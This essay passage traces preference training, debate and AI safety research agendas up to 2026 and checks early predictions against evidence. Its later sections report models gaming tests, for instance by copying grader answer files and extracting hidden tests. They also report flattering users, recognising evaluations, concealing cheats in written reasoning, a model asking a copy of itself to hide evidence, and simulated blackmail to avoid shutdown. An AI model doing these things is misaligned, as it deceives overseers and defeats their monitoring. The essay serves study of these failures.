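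Two other lines of work go back to these writers. One runs from amplification to debate between AI systems, and the other from the five problems of 2016 to the research agendas of 2021 and 2026. The best evidence that earlier work influenced later work is a citation, a shared author or someone's account of their own motives. Resemblance is much weaker evidence, because people often have the same idea independently.

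### Comparing short clips

A person's time is expensive. An agent learning a video game may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch and score it all. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and the agent practised against its predictions. Three processes run at once:

1. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it towards higher predicted reward.
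2. The program picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

Let $\hat{r}$ be the predicted reward at each moment. The reward model adds it up over each clip, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

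$$\hat{P}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^2)}.$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the prediction is 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, as with chess ratings. Training makes people's actual answers as likely as possible under this formula, so an unexpected answer shifts the reward model more than an expected one. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the 73% to 71%.

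On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, some agents matched or beat ordinary training, but the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, or between half an hour and five hours for a whole task. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons would cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about \$25.

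The method is most useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write down a reward for it. For example, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the resulting reward model sometimes captured only part of the game. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. Hibbard had abandoned the idea of a frozen recogniser of happiness for much the same reason, and his remedy was similar too, with people continuing to give feedback while the agent learns. The paper doesn't cite Hibbard, so this is a resemblance rather than an influence. Continued feedback works only if people can see from a clip what is wrong.

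### Where the method came from

The 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* cites Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for its motive, which was that a simple reward often fails to capture what people want. Its method comes from other work. Riad Akrour and colleagues had used the same basic approach in 2012, on problems small enough for them to choose the relevant features by hand. They asked people to compare whole attempts, while the 2017 paper used short clips. Aaron Wilson and colleagues asked for comparisons in a similar way, but tested their method on simulated answers. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had been training agents on live human feedback since 2009.

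Christiano and colleagues said all this themselves, and said their main contribution was making the method work with modern deep learning. They could also have credited the alignment writers with the decision to try. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. Amplification also needs this kind of training, so he wanted to show that it was practical. He considered using simulated judgements, but his manager, Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

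Agent foundations had a smaller part in this. Its influence is easier to see in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an agenda by Leike and colleagues for extending the 2017 method. It cites *Learning What to Value*, a theoretical paper about agents that are unsure of their own utility function, and mathematical work on aligning idealised reinforcement learners. It also cites the blog post by Jack Clark and Amodei about the boat that went in circles. So theorists had described some of the problems, and experimenters in the same small community read their work. The algorithm would probably have been developed without either group, but perhaps not at two leading AI companies in 2017.

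### From summaries to InstructGPT

Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He later said both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) published the language-model version as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. People read four continuations of a text and picked the best, and the reward model learned to predict their choice. A language model can easily drift towards strange text that the reward model has never seen and may score wrongly. The researchers therefore charged it for moving away from the original model. If $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ the new one, $x$ the text and $y$ the continuation, the reward becomes

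$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

If the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write a particular continuation, it loses about $3\beta$ for writing it.

The researchers used 5,000 human comparisons to teach the model to write in a given style, and people preferred the results to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarizing was harder, and even after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, skipping irrelevant ones at the start. People preferred these summaries to ones written by humans, but some judges seem to have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, so the model may have learned what passed a hurried check. The researchers also agreed with the hired judges on only 46% of summary choices, where guessing would give 25%.

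For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked more closely with the people they hired to compare summaries. These judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. A model with 1.3 billion weights, trained using their comparisons, beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate such summaries. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries. The team, led by Christiano, also released 64,832 comparisons for others to use. They wrote that their methods were partly motivated by longer-term concerns about AI that doesn't do what people want.

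*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to other requests, and a reward model learned to predict those rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The work used about 13,000 requests with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings and 31,000 with no human labels.

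People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, give or take three points. This was partly because plain GPT-3 had only learned to continue text and often didn't follow instructions. When GPT-3 was given a few worked examples first, InstructGPT's share fell to 71%. On tasks where the answer should come only from the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

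Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers, not to human values in general. They credited Christiano's 2017 paper with the technique and Leike's 2018 agenda with the aim of acting on the user's intentions. Christiano and Leike were both coauthors of the InstructGPT paper. The link from Christiano's work to InstructGPT is therefore well documented, though the technique has older roots.

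### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Preference training is now one of several sources of reward. Software can check whether a program passes a set of tests or whether the answer to a maths problem matches a known solution. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, attribute much of the recent progress on such tasks to training methods that use these checks. They contrast these tasks with creative writing and the design of experiments, which no program can check. For those, developers still rely heavily on ratings by human experts and other models.

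A model that rates answers needs criteria. Developers may give it a written list of principles, as Anthropic began to do in 2022, or a marking scheme that experts drafted for the task. People then write general rules instead of making thousands of separate judgements, and the rating model has to apply them.

Each source has a weakness. Experts are expensive, and developers usually collect their ratings before training, so the ratings describe answers from an earlier version of the model, a problem the Pong agent also had. Ratings by a model are cheap, but other models can learn to exploit its mistakes. An automatic check is only as good as its test, and a model may pass a poor test without doing the intended task, as happened in the boat race.

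### Debate and help for the judge

RLHF depends on someone being able to tell which of two answers is better. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it. He, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to do so in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which is right.

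Amplification would check a 100-page design document with 111 separate judgements, starting from single pages. In a debate, one system claims that the design is safe, and the other replies that there is a mistake in pages 31 to 40, then that it is on page 37. The judge only has to read page 37. If each question splits into ten parts and there are seven levels, amplification would involve more than a million judgements, while the judge of a debate follows a single path of about seven steps. Christiano and his coauthors used complexity theory to show more generally that, under ideal play, a judge with limited computing power can settle a much larger class of problems by listening to a debate than by checking a single argument.

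The saving disappears if the honest debater can't find the mistake. A dishonest debater may be able to build a long argument that contains an error neither side can locate. Researchers working on debate had described this problem of "obfuscated arguments" by the end of 2020. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Irving and three colleagues, sets out what it would take to argue that a company's system is safe because it was trained through debate. Their argument still needs further assumptions about obfuscated arguments and about how thoroughly training explores the possible behaviours.

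The original proposal made modest claims. Its only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, and the proposal left distributional shift and safe exploration to other methods. It named amplification and debate as the two existing proposals for aligning very capable systems with human preferences.

Leike's agenda describes a related scheme called recursive reward modelling, in which people use RLHF to train models on tasks they can judge, then use those models to help them judge harder tasks. For example, a person who can't assess a whole design might first train one assistant to check calculations and another to look for missing safety features. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a paper produced with the Australian AI Safety Institute, still cites all three proposals (amplification, debate and reward modelling).

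### Testing debate on people and models

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues published a large one, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 200 debates about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each side spoke three times, in at most 100 words.

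The study collected 507 decisions across five experiments. Each person read only one discussion and chose between two statements before and after reading it. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the general subject, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. This let the researchers measure how often a debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

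Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Other people questioned a single adviser, a setup meant to resemble ordinary human feedback, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. A weighted vote among several judges did better than one judge, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The improvement from debate is encouraging, but the final accuracy is not very high. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. With a group that size, the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, so the judges may not have done much better than chance. The adviser was also a weak opponent, because the researchers made it defend each statement in turn, and someone who simply believed it would be right half the time.

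Models did not benefit reliably as judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall might have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar judges, a minority that was right adopted the majority's view more often than a minority that was wrong did, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that discussion favours the truth.

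Earlier in the year, Elasky and colleagues had avoided the unfair adviser by having the first model give the answer it actually believes, with a critic free to agree or disagree. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. With three pairs, a critic improved the weaker judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure of accuracy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. With the other two, the critic made no difference.

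They concluded that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They acknowledged that five pairs are too few to establish this. But removing the rebuttals didn't change the results, which suggests that a single independent criticism may provide most of the benefit.

Both experiments used debate to judge answers, not to train the debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, two other studies from 2026 did use it for training. One found less reward hacking than with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, accuracy on mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debate has moved from theory to experiment, but nobody has shown that it can supervise a system much more capable than the judge.

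### What became of the five problems

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also helped write a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It divides the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that a trained model has inscrutable weights, breaks easily and has no separate parts that an engineer can isolate. Steinhardt had listed almost the same faults in 2015.

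The new agenda keeps the problem of distributional shift but sets a harder standard for it. In its example, a car must handle a stop sign that is tilted, hidden, displayed on a screen, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Hendrycks and colleagues want tests to concentrate on extreme changes that make accuracy drop sharply.

Robustness also covers a kind of failure that the 2016 scheme handled poorly, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong thing. For example, a digital assistant might be able to book a flight with a credit card but book one to the wrong place. This is close to what Soares expected from gradient descent, and it was now part of an agenda for ordinary machine-learning researchers.

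The largest addition is deliberate misuse. Amodei and colleagues covered only accidents, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want monitors that detect malicious users and AI that helps defend against cyberattacks. They also discuss competition between companies, which can lead them to neglect safety. Boeing, for example, cut corners on its 737 MAX to keep up with a rival, and two crashes killed 346 people. Researchers can't remove competitive pressure by designing a better reward function, but they can make safety measures less expensive for companies.

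*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a much wider scope. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its four areas are risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience. Societal resilience is new since the 2025 edition, added because incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough.

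The table matches each problem from 2016 with the nearest topic in the later agendas. The matches are approximate because neither agenda uses the five problems as headings.

| Problem in 2016 | Nearest topic in 2021 | Nearest topic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Robustness; detecting unusual inputs | Agents that are less reliable in use than in tests |
| Reward hacking | Alignment with values that are hard to specify | Specification and validation |
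| Side effects | Alignment, loosely | No heading of its own |
| Scalable oversight | No heading of its own | Checking oversight that AI systems carry out |
| Safe exploration | No heading of its own | Confining agents so that mistakes stay contained |

Scalable oversight has become more urgent because leading developers increasingly use AI internally to supervise other AI, and people may struggle to understand that supervision. Side effects and safe exploration are still concerns, but researchers now rarely use those names. They mostly discuss problems such as an agent deleting the wrong files as part of making agents reliable and limiting what they can access.

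Some of the 2026 priorities are closer to MIRI's concerns than to the five problems. One is the problem that models can tell when people are testing them and may hide abilities or bad behaviour. *Concrete Problems* mentions in passing that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire, and the Singapore report calls this kind of behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Another is interruptibility, which the companion report on agents includes among its ten principles. MIRI had worked on an idealised version of that problem for years.

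The Singapore report may owe at least as much to the research priorities that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published. Those priorities were organised around verification, validity, security and control, and three of these terms reappear as headings in 2026 with little change. Russell and Tegmark sat on the steering committee, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had once played down the danger. The headings are standard engineering terms, so they are weaker evidence of influence than Russell and Tegmark's place on the committee.

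### Whether the work sped up AI

People took these ideas with them as they changed jobs. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, and Christiano took over his team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, who had come from DeepMind, replaced him. Christiano later worked at the Alignment Research Center, a small research organisation. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who coauthored the InstructGPT paper, moved there too. Much of this group's safety research therefore took place at companies that were also trying to build the most capable AI.

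Some people concerned about AI risk thought Christiano's work on RLHF had done harm. He defended it in January 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He argued that researchers need to build the basic method before they can study how it fails. He also thought that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed it anyway. Holding it back, he argued, would have led people to underestimate what the models could do, making later progress more sudden. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

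A critic objected in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic compared its effect to an extra \$10 billion of investment in AI. In the year and a half after GPT-3 came out, Anthropic was the only other laboratory to set up its own RLHF, and it employed many of the same people.

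Christiano replied that GPT-3 itself had improved in the meantime, that ChatGPT was much easier to use, and that most people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought that training on well-written conversations would have had a similar effect. He believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he expected that they would have found RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic wasn't convinced by this example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened if someone had warned him.

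Christiano and the critic disagreed less than they had thought. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at \$200 billion to \$500 billion, which makes \$10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was probably willing to accept that. Neither had a good way to measure how much advanced AI would have been delayed if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, but Christiano guessed one to four weeks and the critic guessed 8 to 16.

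The experiments count against part of Christiano's defence. In the summarisation work, a model trained on preferences easily beat one ten times as large trained by imitation, and InstructGPT made a small model more useful than a huge one. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users, as an example of what happens without RLHF. But it was only an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF.

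Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF is more convincing. Akrour, Wilson and Knox had published the main ideas years earlier, and in 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues independently trained a summariser on human judgements. The claim also limits how much credit he can take. If RLHF would have arrived at about the same time without the alignment researchers, their inventing it did little to speed up commercial AI or make it safer. They are responsible for more of both effects if they brought it forward by several years.

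He conceded that the strongest argument against the value of his work was about timing. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF therefore had to wait, while companies could use RLHF straight away.

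## How their expectations compare with the AI systems of 2026

Christiano was wrong about how soon debate would become useful, and many other predictions in this literature can now be checked too. Checking them one at a time is fairer than ranking the writers, because nearly everyone was right about some things and wrong about others. Several were arguments about what was possible rather than forecasts, so the verdicts on those cover whether it has happened.

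| Question | Claim | Author and year | Present evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made | Known learning methods and more computing power will go a long way | Legg, 2009; Christiano, 2016 | The leading systems are neural networks that learned from data | Right |
| Made | Human-level AI has an even chance of arriving by about 2027 | Legg, 2009 | People disagree about what would count | Open |
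| Made | Reinforcement learning will do most of the work | Christiano, 2016 | Text prediction came first, and reinforcement learning later | Half right |
| Used | A useful AI can display results instead of acting on them | Karnofsky, 2012 | Chatbots did this before agents spread | Right at first |
| Used | People could plausibly build a system that answers questions in English | Amodei and Steinhardt, 2013 | Chatbots do, by a much less transparent method | Right about the product only |
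| Used | Competition will turn tools into agents | Tallinn, 2011; Gwern, 2016 | Coding agents soon followed chatbots | Right |
| Used | Many bounded services will do the work | Drexler, 2019 | One general model often does many jobs | Mixed |
| Used | No project will get far ahead of the others | Hanson, 2008 | Several companies have taken turns in the lead | Right so far |
| Fails | Machines will exploit badly chosen rewards | Wiener, 1960; Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Testers find this in many leading models | Right |
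| Fails | A capable machine will know what people mean | Hibbard, 2006; Steinhardt, 2013 | Models can tell that users don't want them to cheat | Largely right |
| Fails | Knowing this won't make the machine do it | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Some models cheat anyway, and others rarely do | Right as a warning |
| Fails | People can examine a question-answerer's internal state fairly easily | Amodei and Steinhardt, 2013 | Written reasoning helps but can mislead | Mostly wrong |
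| Fails | There will be no series of gradually worse failures to learn from | Yudkowsky, 2013 | People have recorded many small incidents | Wrong so far |

### Text first, reward later

Developers train language models without needing a theory of how intelligence works. They first train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, they have also put much more effort into training models to reason, largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

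It is less clear whether the result is Christiano's prosaic AGI, which has to be able to replicate human behaviour. In *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025), Adam Gleave of the safety research organisation FAR.AI found two readings of the evidence plausible. One is that AI is close to replacing people who do mental work remotely. The other is that the tests prove little, since scientists don't make discoveries by answering multiple-choice questions and programmers do much more than solve well-defined problems. The same disagreement applies to Legg's forecast, which allowed for dates up to about 2040 and so will be hard to refute before then.

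Hardly anyone expected text prediction to come first. Legg imagined a machine that could see, hear and move, and Amodei and colleagues wrote about a cleaning robot. Turing came closest, since his test was a typed conversation and he wanted to give his child machine orders in some language. But he didn't suggest the machine might learn by predicting what people write.

Christiano expected reinforcement learning because a system that copies people has no obvious way to surpass them. Learning to predict text took models further than his argument suggests, but the argument has some support. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the models of 2023 did little better than guessing. According to Gleave, reasoning models reached the level of human experts in January 2025. Reinforcement learning came late and added something valuable, but it still builds on prediction. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero,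 which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first training on worked examples, started as a network trained to predict text.

The order of training matters for safety because a system that learns only from reward learns about people only as far as they affect its score, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text about what people want before reward training begins.

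### From answering to acting

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it was close to the tool Karnofsky described. It displayed an answer, and the user decided what to do with it. In March 2024 a company began private tests of Devin, a coding agent. By the end of 2025, Gleave knew of whole teams that used such agents, including staff with no technical background.

Tallinn told Karnofsky that a short master program could turn a tool into an agent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested models as agents using little more than such a program. It gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output of each, and continues until the model finishes or 15 minutes have passed.

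Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up well. His other argument, that agents would become more intelligent than tool AIs because they could choose what to learn, was only partly right, because models first learned a great deal from a fixed body of text and practiced using tools later.

Karnofsky wanted people to wait for AI tools and use them to work out how to make an agent safe. He hadn't claimed that tools would always remain tools. Chatbots gave people something to experiment on, but companies started selling agents long before anyone had finished the experiments.

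Amodei and Steinhardt are harder to judge. The machine they discussed in 2013 would translate an English question into a precise logical form and look up the answer in a database. In 2023 Gwern wrote that this expectation had aged badly, since nothing in a language model resembles transparent reasoning over a database. Someone replied that language models had still turned out more like oracles than people had imagined, because by default they only answered questions. Gwern's criticism is a little harsh, since Steinhardt had offered the machine as an example of something people might build, and neither man said it would be a neural network. But they were wrong to rely on its transparency when they argued that it would be safe.

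Yudkowsky had said that an oracle without goals would take 50 years longer to build than Friendly AI. Useful question-answering systems arrived nine years later, before anyone had solved Friendly AI. His estimate was for a system with no goals at any level, and he could reply that a chatbot doesn't meet that condition. Even so, his estimate gave people little reason to expect useful question-answering systems to come first.

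He did better on another question. In MIRI's summary of the meeting, Steinhardt expects AIs below human level to have no huge impact on the development of later ones, whereas Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to help build itself. AI researchers increasingly use coding agents in their own work, but these agents are still some way from building their own successors. METR (2026), which tests AI models, didn't believe that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research.

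### One model for many jobs

Drexler's picture fits how people run language models better than it fits the models themselves. Developers train a model centrally and release it, and a user can start each new task with a blank conversation. But the specialist systems in his 2015 report, each with knowledge of a single subject, haven't become the norm. The same model can translate a letter and write a program, so people depend on its training to keep it on the task. This is closer to what he accepted in 2019 than to what he first proposed.

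Drexler's advice to restart a system for every task looks sensible. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games in which researchers could verify whether a model had cheated. When the models kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had started cheating tended to continue. Drexler also wanted several critics to check each other's work, which helps less if they share the same faults. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how ways of cheating spread between coding agents. This spread is a problem for anyone who hopes to use one agent to check another.

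Hanson was right that rivals would keep up. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind overtook each other repeatedly, and models that anyone could download were better than the best models of a year or two before. But he expected this because he thought a mind needs more content than one firm could gather, whereas a single company with enough computing power could extract much of that content from text. He also thought that the first human-level machines would more likely be emulations of human brains, and no such emulation is close. Gleave adds that with many developers, people are only as safe as the least safe model.

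### Rewards that people got wrong

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested that reward hacking might be a general problem, and this idea has the strongest support of any in the paper. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its interim submissions to learn what was in a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

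The cheating made it hard to measure what the model could do. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
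| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, and noted that the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions.

Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that could be completed by taking shortcuts. One task was to search a large log for certain records, which normally takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 took two steps, because it found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them. Overall cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

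The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share the same design and pretraining. V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers and cheated 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning. These percentages fit 1 task and 25 tasks out of 180, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the two models differ in all of their later training, and something other than reinforcement learning might explain part of the gap. The perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks. A model that cheats on 1.7% of tasks would complete 180 of them honestly with probability

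$$(1 - 0.017)^{180} \approx 5\%.$$

Simple precautions, such as hiding the file of answers, removed 88% of the cheating without making the models worse at their tasks. Amodei and colleagues had expected engineers to manage many current problems with fixes of this kind, but they had also expected such fixes to become inadequate. There is some sign of that. Models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also found that most models cheated more as the games got harder.

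A reward can also produce behaviour that nobody would think of testing for. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, several of which became fixated on creatures. In his 2018 critique of amplification, Yudkowsky had complained that Christiano reasoned as if training for something produces exactly that. Yudkowsky thought it produces something that mostly fits but has strange extras, and the goblins are a harmless example.

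Flattery is a more serious failure. Experiments in 2023 showed models changing their answers to agree with the user, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4 that flattered people too much. Gleave also mentions several suicides in which a chatbot had encouraged the person. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that preference training can teach a model to please the people or reward model evaluating it instead of doing the task. Yudkowsky had warned about ways to fool people, and Drexler about the chatbot XiaoIce, so flattery wasn't a complete surprise, but few people expected it to be one of the first failures the public noticed.

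The other problems from 2016 are harder to score. The robot in the side-effects example breaks a vase because its reward doesn't account for vases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) instead rates each case by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what people had asked of it and how it tried to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent overstepped and showed some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

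Yudkowsky remarked that he would be much more optimistic if he expected AI disasters to get worse gradually, which he didn't. These incidents mean that people now have many small failures to study, but they don't show that the next ones will be only slightly larger.

Çağatan and Zhao gave four language models the grid in which the safe path past the lava moves. All four had negative average scores, when about 40 was possible. This is weaker evidence about distributional shift than it looks, because nobody had trained the models on the original layout, so they had no earlier training on the grid to misapply. One model's mistakes came from misjudging its position relative to the lava.

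### Whether knowing is enough

Hibbard thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would know what people mean. Steinhardt agreed that it would have the concepts, but thought nothing would connect them to its actions. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) supports both points. The models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, even though they showed that they knew users didn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked.

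Models can sometimes work out a goal that nobody has stated. In the 2013 conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky doubted that commercial AI would soon do this. His test was whether a machine that had never heard of video games could watch somebody play *Super Mario Bros.* and work out that the player wanted to survive. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out the aim of Çağatan and Zhao's boat race and went round the track almost perfectly. This is an easier test than Yudkowsky's, because the model had certainly read about games and might have read about this one. But he had thought that AI would need a sudden jump in ability before it formed concepts at that level, and that now looks wrong.

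The evidence on whether training attaches behaviour to these concepts supports two readings. The hopeful reading is that it does, though imperfectly. Some models almost never cheat on ordinary tasks, and the two DeepSeek models show how much the later training matters. Clear instructions can also help. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its score on the hidden measure rose from −9 to 22. On this reading, reward hacking is a fault in how people train and test models, and better rewards and fewer loopholes can reduce it.

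The worrying interpretation is that the concept has little influence once the reward favors something else. Qwen3-235B-Instruct still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no instructions about the goal. MIRI reports tests in which the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request clearly didn't stop the cheating. Other experiments found that instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating without eliminating it.

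Further training on a bad reward can make a model's behavior worse. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward in the gridworlds. Their visible scores rose, but their hidden scores didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned reward, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one. Telling them to explore more didn't help.

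Good behaviour isn't always evidence of good intentions either. In the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden measure, about the maximum, because it didn't avoid being interrupted. But it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. After walking into the tile and being shut down, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

Hibbard's view that understanding what people want would nearly be enough now looks wrong, and Yudkowsky was right that a machine can understand this and do something else. His more frightening prediction, that a machine will behave well until it is powerful enough to take over, has much less support. Most of the cheating on record is fairly overt and usually aimed at a better score on the current task. The closest evidence for his prediction comes from simulations that Gleave describes, in which many models resorted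 to blackmail after reading emails that said people might shut them down, though nobody had told them to resist. Agent foundations researchers predicted this kind of behaviour, but a staged scenario can't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

### Reading what the machine wrote

In 2013 Amodei and Steinhardt thought that examining an oracle's internal state shouldn't be too hard. Yudkowsky expected it to be opaque at first and only partly transparent later. He was right about the weights of neural networks. Neither side foresaw that models would write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before answering, which gives people something to read even if they can't interpret the weights.

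This reasoning is often informative. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received clues to the answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from that writing that it was using one. In Thaman's tests, the model wrote an explicit reason for its actions in 72% of the episodes of cheating. One model that had invented its results wrote that it was prioritising a valid submission because time was short.

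But people can't count on this. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, agents submitted code containing a cheat, and their reasoning either omitted the cheat or presented it as legitimate, or even as a precaution. The model could recognise the same trick as cheating, but rationalised it when judging its own work. This is quite close to the harmless label in Yudkowsky's story about the malaria treatment. Amodei's remedy of asking about the plan's consequences works only if the answers are honest.

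Models also notice when people are testing them, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested a capable agent might. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment to a substantial extent. OpenAI had told METR about incidents with the model, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, since it would probably catch worse ones too. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its written reasoning, because such training would have given the model an incentive to hide its intentions.

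METR also said that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A developer who sees fewer bad incidents can't tell from that alone whether training has taught the model to behave better or to hide its misbehaviour better. Monitoring written reasoning also comes close to breaking Taylor and colleagues' rule against methods that rely on a system's ignorance, because a model can easily find out that people read what it writes.

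### What nearly everyone missed

The cleaning robot learns to cheat because cheating earns it reward in training, but language models can cheat on tasks they have never trained on. Çağatan and Zhao's larger models exploited the gridworlds without being trained on them, and o3 copied the grader's answers in a test that gave it no reward. They probably acquired the habit, or at least the ability, in earlier training. So a developer can't prevent cheating just by choosing a good reward for the final task.

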